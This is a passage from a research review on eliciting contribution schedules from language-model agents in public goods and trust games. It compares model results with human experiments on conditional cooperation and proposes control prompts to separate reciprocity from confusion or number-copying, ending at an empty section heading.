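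The second-mover questions distinguished agents with different dispositions, but this was an easy test because the training examples used the same game and even the same action labels. In the trust game, the first player can invest money with the second, who decides whether to return some of it. A selfish second player would return nothing, but the selfish agent returned money in 55% of replies. The rule that the researchers had trained for the prisoner's dilemma carried over only partly to the trust game, which has a similar temptation.

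### Slopes in the public goods game

A sequential prisoner's dilemma gives the second player only two levels of cooperation to respond to. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used the four-player public goods game, with the standard 20 tokens and return of 0.4. It tested three Qwen 2.5 models, which anyone can download, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

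Teo asked about 11 contribution levels, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2. A separate prompt for each level stated that the other three participants each gave that amount, and Teo repeated each prompt 20 times. Teo did this at five temperatures, and each slope below summarises the 220 answers at one temperature. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Temperature | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
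|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.17) | 0.55 (0.15) |
| 0.5 | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.34 (0.18) | 0.70 (0.07) |
| 0.7 | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.27 (0.17) | 0.57 (0.09) |
| 1.0 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.16) | 0.49 (0.08) |
| 1.3 | 0.14 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.17) | 0.47 (0.08) |

The slope rises with model size at every temperature, but the evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model's place in the middle is weak. Its slopes are all less than two standard errors from zero, while the smallest model's are about 2.5 to 3.5 standard errors from zero. At every temperature, the 7-billion-parameter model also differs from each of the other two by less than two standard errors. Only the largest and smallest models clearly differ, and that difference could reflect a better grasp of the task as easily as a stronger inclination to reciprocate.

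The large standard errors also suggest that a straight line describes the 7-billion model poorly. With 220 answers between 0 and 20, an ordinary standard error could not exceed about 0.11, even if every answer were 0 or 20. Teo reports standard errors of 0.16 to 0.18, so Teo probably fitted the line to the average answer at each of the 11 levels. If so, those averages typically missed the line by around 3.5 tokens, while the line rose by only 5 to 7 tokens from one end to the other. The schedule may have a jump or a hump, but Teo reports only the slopes.

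For the same reason, the 32-billion-parameter model's slope of about 0.5 doesn't show whether the model consistently matched half of what others contributed or gave a mix of full matches and zeros. The spread of answers at each contribution level would have helped distinguish the two.

A more serious problem is that Teo's prompt described a repeated game. The task ran "over 10 rounds" with the same four participants, and each player would see the others' contributions after every round. Teo calls the elicitation single-shot because each question stood alone, but the 32-billion-parameter model's slope may reflect an investment in later rounds. However, the model mostly kept contributing when a different prompt announced the final round, so it may not have been planning ahead.

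Teo also places the largest model within a "human band" of 0.5 to 0.7, which he attributes to Fischbacher and colleagues' 2001 experiment, although two of the model's five slopes fall slightly below it. Fischbacher and colleagues' classification doesn't set a range for the slope. Because free riders have a slope of 0 and exact matchers have a slope of 1, such a band could describe an average but not the typical student. Eichenseer and Moser provide a clearer benchmark, an average slope of 0.67 among their online workers. The Qwen slopes are close to that or somewhat below it, but those workers played only one round.

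### When agents take less because others take more

The most recent schedules come from a game in which four agents drew on a common stock of materials that partly regrew after each of eight periods. Each agent could take up to 36 units per period. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro on this game in *Same Method, Different Task*.

Each of the three conditions had 60 agents per model. In one, the materials served only the current period's needs. In another, each agent had its own reserve of 50 units, used 20 units per period to keep running, and left the game permanently if the reserve ran out. The third didn't specify what happened to the materials. After the last period, each surviving agent stated how much it would take if the others withdrew a given amount on average, for ten amounts from 0 to 36.

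Most of the schedules sloped downwards, meaning the agent took less when the others took more. The table shows how common these schedules were.

| Model | Nothing carries over | Own reserve at risk | Use of materials not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 95% | 51% | 95% |

Downes and colleagues treat this pattern as equivalent to conditional cooperation, reasoning that holding back while others exploit the stock is cooperative. The pattern is generous, but it is the opposite of matching. Leaving units in the stock amounts to contributing them, so if the others each take 4 units more and the agent responds by taking 2 less, the agent is contributing more when the others contribute less. The 2001 rule would classify that schedule as "other".

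The comparison with people depends on which agents are labeled conditional cooperators. By the researchers' count, Claude's mix of types in the first condition overlaps with the Zurich mix by 56%. The overlap falls to about 8% if the label covers only agents that took more when others took more.

The description of the game gives a good reason for a falling schedule, because a stock that regrows can support only a certain total withdrawal, which leaves more to take when the others take little. When nothing carried over, Llama's agents took 30 units or more at the lowest levels, which was roughly what the stock could spare. In the standard public goods game, an extra token does the same amount of good however much the others give. A model that compensates for others in the stock game could therefore match them in the public goods game with the same preferences.

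As programmed, however, the game contained no conflict between individual and group interests. Every agent received whatever it asked for, the stock could never collapse, and no agent's outcome depended on the others. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this. None of the 493 completed schedules showed free riding, defined here as taking the maximum at every level. But taking the maximum harmed nobody, so the result mostly shows how the models responded to a story about a shared resource.

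Putting the agent's own reserve at risk changed some schedules. To last eight periods, an agent had to take at least 13.75 units per period on average. When the others took little, Llama's agents asked for about 12 units less than they did when nothing carried over, and Nova's for about 9 less. Both asked for slightly more than they needed to survive. Claude's schedule did not measurably change. The share of Nova's agents that took more when others took more rose from 3% to 27%.

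Those figures leave out 47 of the 180 agents with a reserve. These 47 had been taking the least, and their reserves ran out before the end, so they never filled in a schedule. The surviving agents had all just played eight periods, which may have affected their answers.

Some newer models compensate in a similar way during actual play. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports on groups of six agents in a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group has to raise a target amount to avoid a possible loss. Grok 4.20 contributed especially generously, and most models gave less when more of their partners were copies of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing once the group had reached the target, when they had little reason to continue. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start, even while the group was still short of the target. Qwen3-235B did not give less when it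 had more Grok partners.

These results are direct responses rather than schedules, and a target changes the incentives much as a limited stock does. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that language models naturally match their partners. Whether a model gives more or less to a generous group may depend on whether the group still needs its contribution.

### Which models have a schedule

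None of the four studies that collected schedules asked a model to fill in the full contribution table for the standard one-shot public goods game.

| Models | Game | Played once? | Whole schedule in one reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o and its trained versions, o3-mini, o4-mini | Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Public goods game | No, ten rounds described | No |
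| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Amazon Nova Pro | Withdrawal from a shared stock | No, after eight periods | Yes |

No published schedule appears to exist for GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.20, or for any of the strongest models available in late 2026. For other recent models, the nearest substitute is the set of written strategies that Willis and colleagues collected from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They found that few of the strategies for the public goods game would cooperate while opponents were defecting, but all the strategies were written for repeated play with an assigned attitude.

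Researchers can also estimate a kind of schedule from repeated play. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed agents in networks and calculated how often they cooperated after different numbers of their neighbours had cooperated. In one condition, the agents' cooperation rates typically differed from people's by about 5 percentage points when the agent had defected in the previous round, and by about 34 points when it had cooperated. A one-shot schedule leaves out this dependence on the agent's own last move. However, a schedule estimated from repeated play mixes the agent's response to its neighbours with its plans for later rounds.

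Most single-round results for newer models come from decisions made without knowing what the others will do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. A contribution schedule would show whether these models are free riders or matchers who expect their partners to defect.

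## Whether a rising schedule shows reciprocity

Suppose a model fills in the standard table and matches the others' contributions on every line. Reciprocity would explain this, but so would a dislike of unequal earnings, a wish to do what others do, or a misreading of the payoffs. A language model might also copy the number on each line of the prompt, or give a rising pattern because that seems to be the expected answer.

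Since at least 2010, economists have debated most of these explanations as they apply to people, and their experiments suggest ways to separate them in an AI agent.

### What different preferences predict

The best-known model of a dislike of inequality comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. It subtracts two penalties from a player's own payoff:

U = own payoff − α × (average amount behind the others) − β × (average amount ahead of the others)

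The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1.

All four players receive the same amount from the pot, so their earnings differ only by what they kept. If the others each give x tokens and the agent gives a smaller amount c, the agent ends x − c tokens ahead of each of them. Giving one more token lowers the agent's earnings by 0.6 and its lead by 1, so U changes by β − 0.6. Once the agent gives x, each further token still lowers its earnings by 0.6 but now puts it 1 token further behind each of the others, so U falls by 0.6 + α.

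An agent with β above 0.6 therefore matches the others at every level, and an agent with β below 0.6 gives nothing at any level. If the others each give 10, for example, an agent that matches them ends with 26 tokens. An agent that gives nothing ends with 32, which is 10 more than each of the others. With β at 0.8, those 32 tokens are worth only 24 to it, so it matches. With β at 0.5, they are worth 27, so it gives nothing.

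Simple altruism produces the flat schedule described earlier. If w is the weight an agent puts on each other player's payoff, contributing one more token changes U by 1.2w − 0.6, so the agent contributes all 20 tokens when w is above 0.5 and none when it is below.

A norm follower can match the others' contributions exactly or give less than they do. Fallucchi and colleagues (2022) use a formula in which a player who gives less than the others' average bears a psychological cost of ρ times the square of the shortfall. In the standard game, the player does best by giving about 0.3/ρ tokens less than the average. If ρ is 0.1, the player gives 3 tokens less than the average, or nothing if the average is 3 or less. If ρ is above roughly 0.6, the psychological cost of falling even one token short exceeds the gain from keeping that token, so the player matches the average exactly.

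Reciprocity, a dislike of inequality and a strong norm all fit a matching schedule equally well. None of the three formulas predicts giving half of what the others give, although this is one of the most common human patterns and is close to the slope of the largest Qwen model.

The formulas give different predictions when the others contribute unequal amounts. In *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, Cheung (2012) derived that an agent with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences never gives more than the lowest of the others' contributions. If it gave more, its earnings would fall further behind the lowest giver's, and its smaller lead over the rest would not make up for this. The same is true with four players and a return of 0.4. If the others give 0, 10 and 20, such an agent gives nothing, while an agent that matches the average gives 10.

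Cheung asked 123 students in Australia how much they would contribute in a three-player game for each combination of the other two players' contributions. The students gave less when the other two contributed more unequally, with the average held constant. This fits a dislike of inequality, but Cheung notes that it also fits a theory of reciprocity proposed by the economist Robert Sugden in 1984, in which people are obliged to match only the lowest contribution.

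### People who cooperate with computers

All these formulas assume that the player understands the payoffs. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested that assumption by replacing the other three players with computers. Participants knew that the computers contributed at random and that nobody received the computers' earnings, so anyone who understood the game had no reason to contribute.

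According to a passage from the paper quoted by ZME Science, 36 of the 72 participants (50%) still gave more when the computers gave more, 15 (21%) always gave nothing, and 21 (29%) showed some other pattern. These shares are close to those in Zurich, where the partners were human. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that people who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and that passing the standard control questions did not guarantee understanding.

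In a much larger experiment in Lausanne, 845 people completed the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports these results for the standard game:

| Measure | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Exact matchers (included above) | 10% | 8% |
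| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution over all lines | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

Only 7% of the participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing, as a reciprocator who understood the game would. About 65% cooperated conditionally with both. One group of 64 started with 0 already entered on every line, and 70% of them changed the entries to give tokens to computers.

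Some of these people may have carried over a habit of cooperating that serves them well in daily life, rather than being confused. The Lausanne paper argues that the same habit could then be driving their answers with human partners, in which case the table still doesn't show what they want for the others.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, defend the older view. They required participants to answer a quiz correctly before playing, which reduced the share of conditional cooperators among people playing with computers to between 15% and 25%. They argue that people who gave when playing with computers did so mainly because of social norms.

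Two groups of critics were unconvinced. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in one of the two studies still failed a question from the 2016 experiment after passing the quiz. The question was whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others give, and the correct answer is no. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the study had no comparison group with an easier quiz, so it couldn't show that the quiz reduced confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues answered the first letter in *Reply to Strømland et al*, arguing that experiments should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

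Another experiment favours the view that a rising schedule shows reciprocity. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise individual income and group income. This had no statistically significant effect on their schedules. People who match others' contributions after reading that it costs them money are probably not trying to earn more.

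The two sides disagree mostly about what to call the part of the slope that remains when nobody benefits. That part isn't reciprocity under either description, so its size matters more than its name for measuring reciprocity.

### Matchers who stop matching when it hurts everyone

Fallucchi and colleagues changed the payoffs to make blind matching costly. They had 148 people in England fill in tables for four games, each with 20 tokens, four players and a return of 0.4. One was the standard game. In the other three, the tokens varied in value when kept in the private account, and the first few a player contributed were worth less in that account than the 40 pence each returned to the player from the pot.

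In the simplest of the three, a selfish player should give exactly 7 tokens whatever the others do. Giving less lowers everyone's earnings. If the others each give 2, a player who also gives 2 instead of 7 earns 75 pence less, and each of the others earns £2 less. Someone who matches out of confusion or habit would give 2 anyway.

In the standard game, 27% of the participants were strong conditional cooperators. In the new game, these participants typically gave about 7 when the others gave less than 7, and matched them one for one above that. The pattern was similar when the selfish amount rose or fell with the others' contributions. Only four of the 148 participants systematically made choices that hurt everyone in all three new games.

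Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that most strong matchers understand the payoffs and follow a social norm of doing their share only when that helps the group. They reject dislike of inequality as an explanation because an extremely inequality-averse player would also match low contributions. However, this assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. In the game with the fixed selfish amount, a player with β (dislike of being ahead) above about 0.66 and α (dislike of being behind) at zero would give 7 at the low levels and match at the high ones. That combination may be odd in a person, but it would be unsurprising in an AI agent that had learned not to take advantage of others and did not mind earning less than they do.

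Their screens also showed what each token would earn in either account, which makes the game easier to understand. Free riders contributed 0.1 tokens unconditionally on average, compared with 1.8 in earlier samples, where participants typed numbers into boxes. Yet the shares of own-maximisers and strong matchers did not differ significantly from those in the earlier samples. If confusion explained most exact matching, the clearer screens should have made it less common.

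### Dividing up the slope

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) provide the most direct evidence on reciprocity in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*. They had 191 students in Prague fill in four tables for the same public goods game, removing one possible motive at a time. Each player had 10 tokens, and the return was 0.75.

| What determined the others' contributions | What the number on each line meant | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
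|---|---|---|---|
| Their own choices | Their average contribution | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| The choices of three people outside the group | Their average contribution | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| A computer's random draw | Their average contribution | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| A computer's random draw | An unrelated random number | 0.322 | 40.8% |

In the second table, the group members didn't choose their contributions, so there was no kindness to repay. Removing reciprocity this way lowered the slope by only about 0.002. The random draw in the third table also removed conformity, since it gave no information about what other people do, and the slope fell by another 0.052. In the last table, the number on each line was unrelated to anyone's contribution or earnings. This removed inequality aversion and lowered the slope by 0.118.

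The remaining 0.322, almost two-thirds of the original slope, came from people giving more when a meaningless number was higher. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this mainly to confusion and anchoring, the tendency of answers to shift towards an irrelevant number. With separate groups of 60 people and clearer instructions, this share was 59%, and it was still 45% among those who got every quiz question right.

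Reciprocity may matter more than the estimate of 0.002 implies. The subtraction is valid only if the motives have additive effects, but a student with two sufficient reasons to match would keep matching after losing one. If many students both repaid kindness and disliked being ahead, removing reciprocity first would barely change the slope. The high return also makes inequality aversion more likely to produce matching. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player matches if β exceeds 1 minus the return, which is 0.25 here and 0.6 in the standard game.

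These results are compatible with those from England because the slope averages over everyone and strong matchers are a minority. The weak conditional cooperators in the English sample answered much less consistently and made half of the choices that hurt everyone. Confusion and anchoring may be concentrated in this group. The Lausanne figures fit this explanation less well, since nearly as many people exactly matched computers as exactly matched humans.

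A form with 21 lines, each giving a different contribution by others, may also suggest to participants that their entries ought to differ. In *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2025) let some participants enter one fixed amount for all cases or have a computer pick an amount at random from a range they chose. The game had two players with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.75.

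| Share of conditional cooperators | No way out | Way out offered |
|---|---|---|
| Number shows the partner's contribution | 65.0% | 39.7% |
| Number is random and unrelated | 28.6% | 4.6% |

Random entries would make about 5% of people look like conditional cooperators, so giving people ways to avoid a conditional schedule removed essentially all of the spurious cooperation. It also removed more than a third of the apparent cooperation with real partners. Katuščák and Miklánek acknowledge that some people may have chosen a fixed amount because it was less work than filling in 11 tickets, but reply that a preference is hard to call meaningful if people give it up for a slightly shorter form. Even so, almost 40% still cooperated conditionally when they could easily have avoided it, which is strong evidence that the behaviour exists.

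### Controls for an AI agent

The controls below are proposals for AI agents, adapted from the human experiments where possible. Each one changes only part of the sample prompt. Human participants who fill in several tables may carry their answers over from one to the next, but a model can answer each version in a fresh conversation.

The table lists what different agents should do if they understand the prompt. "Matches" means giving what the others give at every level. A single number in the first four answer columns applies to all levels.

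| Agent | Standard game | Lottery sets the others' contributions | Nobody receives the others' earnings | Return of 3 | Others kept 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Altruist, w above 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inequality-averse, β above 0.6 | Matches | Matches | 0 | 20 if α is below 2 | 15 |
| Strict reciprocator | Matches | Same at every level | 0 | Probably 20 | 15 |
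| Strong norm follower | Matches | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Number copier | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches | 5 |

#### Contributions set by lottery

The prompt could include the text, "A random draw decides how many tokens each of the other three players puts in account B. They have no say in it." The payoffs don't change, so inequality aversion and altruism should have the same effect as before. A reciprocator has nothing to reciprocate, so its schedule should flatten.

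If the slope is 0.9 in the standard game and 0.2 under the lottery, the agent is responding to the fact that the others chose their contributions. That could still be conformity. To check, the designer can copy the others' contributions from the choices of three agents in a different group, as in the second Prague table. An agent that conforms to a norm can still follow those choices, but a strict reciprocator has no reason to reward its own group for contributions its members didn't choose.

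A slope of 0.9 in both versions is harder to interpret, because the agent may not be reciprocating at all, or it may be reciprocating and also have another reason to match. The other controls can narrow this down.

#### Partners that gain nothing

The sample prompt already describes the agent's partners as AI agents acting for people, so telling the agent that they are computers isn't enough. The prompt has to make clear that no one benefits from the partners' tokens: "The other three players are simple programs that put random amounts in account B. Nobody receives the tokens they end with." The agent's own tokens are still worth 1 cent each to its user.

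Every token in account B now costs the user 0.6 cents and helps nobody. Any slope that remains must come from copying, misreading the payoffs, habit or the form of the question. Subtracting it from the slope in the standard game gives a rough estimate of how much of that slope depends on someone benefiting. This relies on the assumption, also made in the Prague experiment, that the motives are additive. The designer should do the subtraction separately for each wording to show how much the estimate varies.

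Only 7% of the Lausanne participants gave nothing here but matched others' contributions in the standard game. A model that does the same is responding to whether its tokens help someone, though its motive could be either reciprocity or inequality aversion.

#### A return above 1

Selfish and altruistic agents should both give everything at the return of 1.2 suggested earlier, but that return is too low to rule out inequality aversion. Suppose the others each give 5. If the agent also gives 5, everyone ends with 39 tokens. If it gives 20, it ends with 42 and the others with 57 each, so an inequality-averse agent may prefer to give 5.

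The agent gains 3 tokens and falls 15 behind, so it prefers to match if α is above 0.2. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, every agent that matches in the standard game has an α above 0.6 and would therefore match here too. At a return of r, an agent that minds being behind holds back only if α exceeds r − 1. A return of 3 raises the threshold to 2, which would be a very strong dislike of being behind.

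The prompt would then say that every 10 tokens in account B pay 30 tokens to each player, and the worked example would change to match. An agent that still enters 5 when the others contribute 5 may be copying the number, or may have one of the reasons already given for matching at a return above 1. An agent that matches to punish low contributors should give everything when the lottery sets their contributions, so combining the two controls would test for that reason.

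#### Telling the agent what the others kept

People sometimes anchor on a number they are shown, and a language model might simply repeat it. In the usual table, copying the number and matching the others' average contribution produce the same answer. They produce different answers if the prompt instead gives the average number of tokens the others kept and asks how many the agent would contribute.

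If the others kept 5 of their 20 tokens, they gave 15. A matcher gives the 15 that they gave, while a copier gives the 5 that they kept. The copier gives 0 when the others kept nothing and 20 when they kept everything, so its schedule has a slope of −1 when plotted against what the others gave. A matcher's schedule has a slope of 1. The row where the others kept 10 doesn't distinguish the two, because both give 10.

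Averaging can hide copying: if half of a model's tables copy and half match, the average contribution is 10 on every line.

A small drop in the slope would be weak evidence of copying, because a model could also find the reworded version harder. Fosgaard and Wengström note that describing the public goods game as taking instead of giving changes the number of people who misunderstand it. A reversed slope would be stronger evidence, because copying predicts it and few other explanations do. A model that misread "kept" as "put in" would produce the same reversal, but then its original schedule couldn't be trusted as a response to what the others did either.

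#### A way out and unequal contributions

A control adapted from the human studies tests whether the prompt's wording produces rising schedules. The sample prompt asks for a contribution "for each average amount", which invites the agent to vary its answers. A second version could let the agent choose between a separate amount for each line and a single amount for all of them. An agent that chooses the single amount can write it on every line, so that both answers are equally long. If the share of rising schedules drops sharply with the second version, the original wording was producing some of them.

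The other control shows the agent three separate contributions instead of their average. The designer could compare 10, 10 and 10 with 0, 10 and 20, which have the same average. An agent that gives 10 in the first case and 0 in the second fits both Fehr and Schmidt's model and Sugden's version of reciprocity. An agent that gives 10 in both cases is responding to the average, and a dislike of inequality as Fehr and Schmidt define it can't explain its schedule. Repeating both cases with the contributions set by lottery would separate the two theories, because only the inequality-averse agent should keep matching the lowest contribution.

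## How much skill the task demands and how to test for it

These controls all assume that the agent understands the prompt. A model that misreads the payoffs could fill in almost any schedule, and a researcher could mistake that schedule for a preference. The contribution table demands less skill than most games, though, because every line states what the others gave.

### What the agent doesn't have to work out

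In a repeated game, a player has to remember what the others did, predict what they will do next, and update that prediction as the game goes on. A player who knows when the game ends can also use backward induction, working out the best move in the last round and reasoning back to the present. An agent can fill in the contribution table without remembering past rounds, predicting what the others will do, modeling how they think, or planning for later rounds. Only the unconditional contribution still involves a guess about the others.

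*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) shows how unreliable models can be at the steps the table removes. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who acted according to fixed probabilities. The model had to infer these probabilities from past rounds. The researchers asked the model what it believed about the opponent, and also trained linear predictors, called probes, to read the same information from its internal activations.

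The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own statements, so the models did not report everything they had worked out. But the internal information also became less accurate when the opponent's behavior was more complex. For the larger models, the probes identified which of two types the opponent was with over 75% accuracy when the types differed in one simple way. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in two kinds of round. The models also revised their beliefs less accurately as a game went on.

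The models also had trouble acting on their beliefs. In about 95% of games, the best response to the belief the probe found would have earned more than the model's own play. Stating that belief in the prompt changed what the models did but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. This matters for contribution schedules because each line of the table also states what the others contribute and leaves the agent to respond.

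| Step | Repeated game | Contribution table |
|---|---|---|
| Remember what the others did | Needed | Not needed |
| Infer how the others will behave | Needed | Not needed |
| Plan for later rounds | Needed | Not needed |
| Understand the payoffs | Needed | Needed |
| Turn the others' behaviour into a choice | Needed | Needed |
| Give consistent answers at every level | Not needed | Needed |

Newer models choose actions better, but still make mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini would have improved its payoff by playing the best response to its own stated belief in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. Each line of the contribution table has 21 possible amounts.

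However, the choice is easier in the standard public goods game than in these games, where the payoffs were random and the best action depended on the opponent. A selfish agent only has to compare 0.4 with 1, an agent that wants the group to earn the most compares 1.6 with 1, and a matcher copies a number. All three have to read the rules correctly, do a little arithmetic and apply the same principle on all 21 lines.

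### Why larger models may have steeper slopes

Teo collected much steeper slopes from the largest Qwen model than from the smallest. The larger model may have been more inclined to match others' contributions, or it may have understood the task better. The second explanation is less likely if the task is easy, because a model's size should then make little difference to how well it can express a preference.

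Random errors alone could produce the difference. Suppose a model gives exactly what the others give, except that a share e of its entries are random numbers from 0 to 20. Its average schedule has a slope of 1 − e and an intercept of 10e. If 80% of its entries are random, the slope is 0.2, about what Teo found for the smallest model. An agent that deliberately gives a fifth of what the others give has the same slope, but its intercept is 0 instead of 8. Teo reports only slopes, so readers can't tell these two cases apart.

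Teo's other results give some support to the idea that larger models understand more. When the prompt described the public goods game in competitive rather than cooperative terms, smaller models contributed more and larger ones contributed less. Teo interprets this as a sign that the larger models understood the wording.

But a steeper slope did not always go with deeper strategic reasoning. Teo also asked the models to pick a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. Players who reason further about one another choose lower numbers. The 32-billion-parameter model chose 44.4 at every temperature, above the human average of 36.7.

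The simplest way to decide between the two explanations is to tell each model to match the others' contributions. If the smallest model then produces a slope near 1, it can do the task, and its usual slope of about 0.2 must have another cause, such as a weaker inclination to match. If its slope stays near 0.2 even then, its ordinary schedule is very weak evidence of what it prefers. Nobody appears to have run this test.

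Confusion may also bias the slope in different directions. It seems to make people's schedules rise, but it would flatten the schedules of a small model that answers partly at random. A researcher therefore can't correct for poor understanding by assuming that the true slope is always lower than the measured one.

### Whether reasoning makes models contribute less

Two 2025 studies found that models trained to reason before answering contributed less than ordinary ones. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game in which each of four players contributed either all of their 100 points or none. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.5 points to every player. Li and Shirado asked each model 100 times.

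| Model without reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |

Only the Claude pair compares the same model with and without reasoning switched on, and it shows the smallest change. The other reasoning models may also differ from their counterparts in training.

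Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, which avoids that problem. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, and most of the drop had happened by five or six. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and one chain ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so that chain gave the model a goal as well as more reasoning steps.

The order of the options may also have affected the results, because contributing was always Option A. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B strongly favoured actions labelled A, whereas reasoning models mostly had no such bias. If GPT-4o or Gemini shared this bias, some of their contributions were due to the label. The label can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 chose Option A in only 23% of replies.

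More importantly, these are all unconditional contributions. Reasoning may make a model less willing to cooperate, or only more pessimistic about what the others will contribute. In groups that played ten rounds, o1 began by contributing about 20% of the time but contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. A strict free rider would not do this in a single round, but in a repeated game even a selfish player may respond to the others. A contribution schedule from o1 would help determine which explanation is right.

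The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which let its members reward and punish each other. The agents then contributed up to 20 tokens. The table shows their average contributions and how often they free-rode, which the study defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Free riding |
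|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs.

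This game also required far more strategy than filling in a contribution table. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it among the members, so an agent got back 0.23 of each token it contributed in a group of seven, 0.8 in a group of two and 1.6 on its own. An agent had to predict who would join, what they would give and whether they would punish, so its contributions reflect those predictions as well as its willingness to cooperate.

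Evidence from newer models doesn't show a consistent effect of reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including three pairs in which one model used reasoning and the other didn't. The last two columns below show the cooperation rate after the opponent cooperated minus the rate after the opponent defected, in percentage points. In repeated play, this difference is a rough equivalent of the slope.

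| Pair | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning | Response without reasoning | Response with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% | 42.9 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% | 46.0 | 27.9 |

Reasoning barely changed how much Claude or Gemini cooperated or how strongly they responded to their opponent. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3 overall but responded less to what its opponent did. A change in how much a model gives therefore doesn't reliably predict a change in the slope of its contribution schedule.

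The most recent study of this kind, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. The three models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with a generous partner and 17.7% with an exploitative one. In one-shot games, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected, with or without reasoning. Models that cooperate mainly to influence later rounds would produce both results. Claude is a partial exception, because it still cooperated with generous partners in the last round, when GPT-5.2 always defected.

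### An easy task can still depend on capability

Results can still depend on a model's capability even when the task involves no strategy. A weak model may make mistakes that flatten its schedule, while a strong one may treat the task as a puzzle, work out the selfish answer and enter zeros. Two models with the same disposition could then produce different schedules because only one did the calculation.

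Capability and disposition may also change together in training. A developer that makes a larger model often changes the training data and feedback too, so the new model may both understand the game better and give more or less weight to the other players' payoffs. An easier task reduces differences in understanding but not differences in disposition. The tests below address only understanding, and they are proposals for AI agents.

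### Control questions about the payoffs

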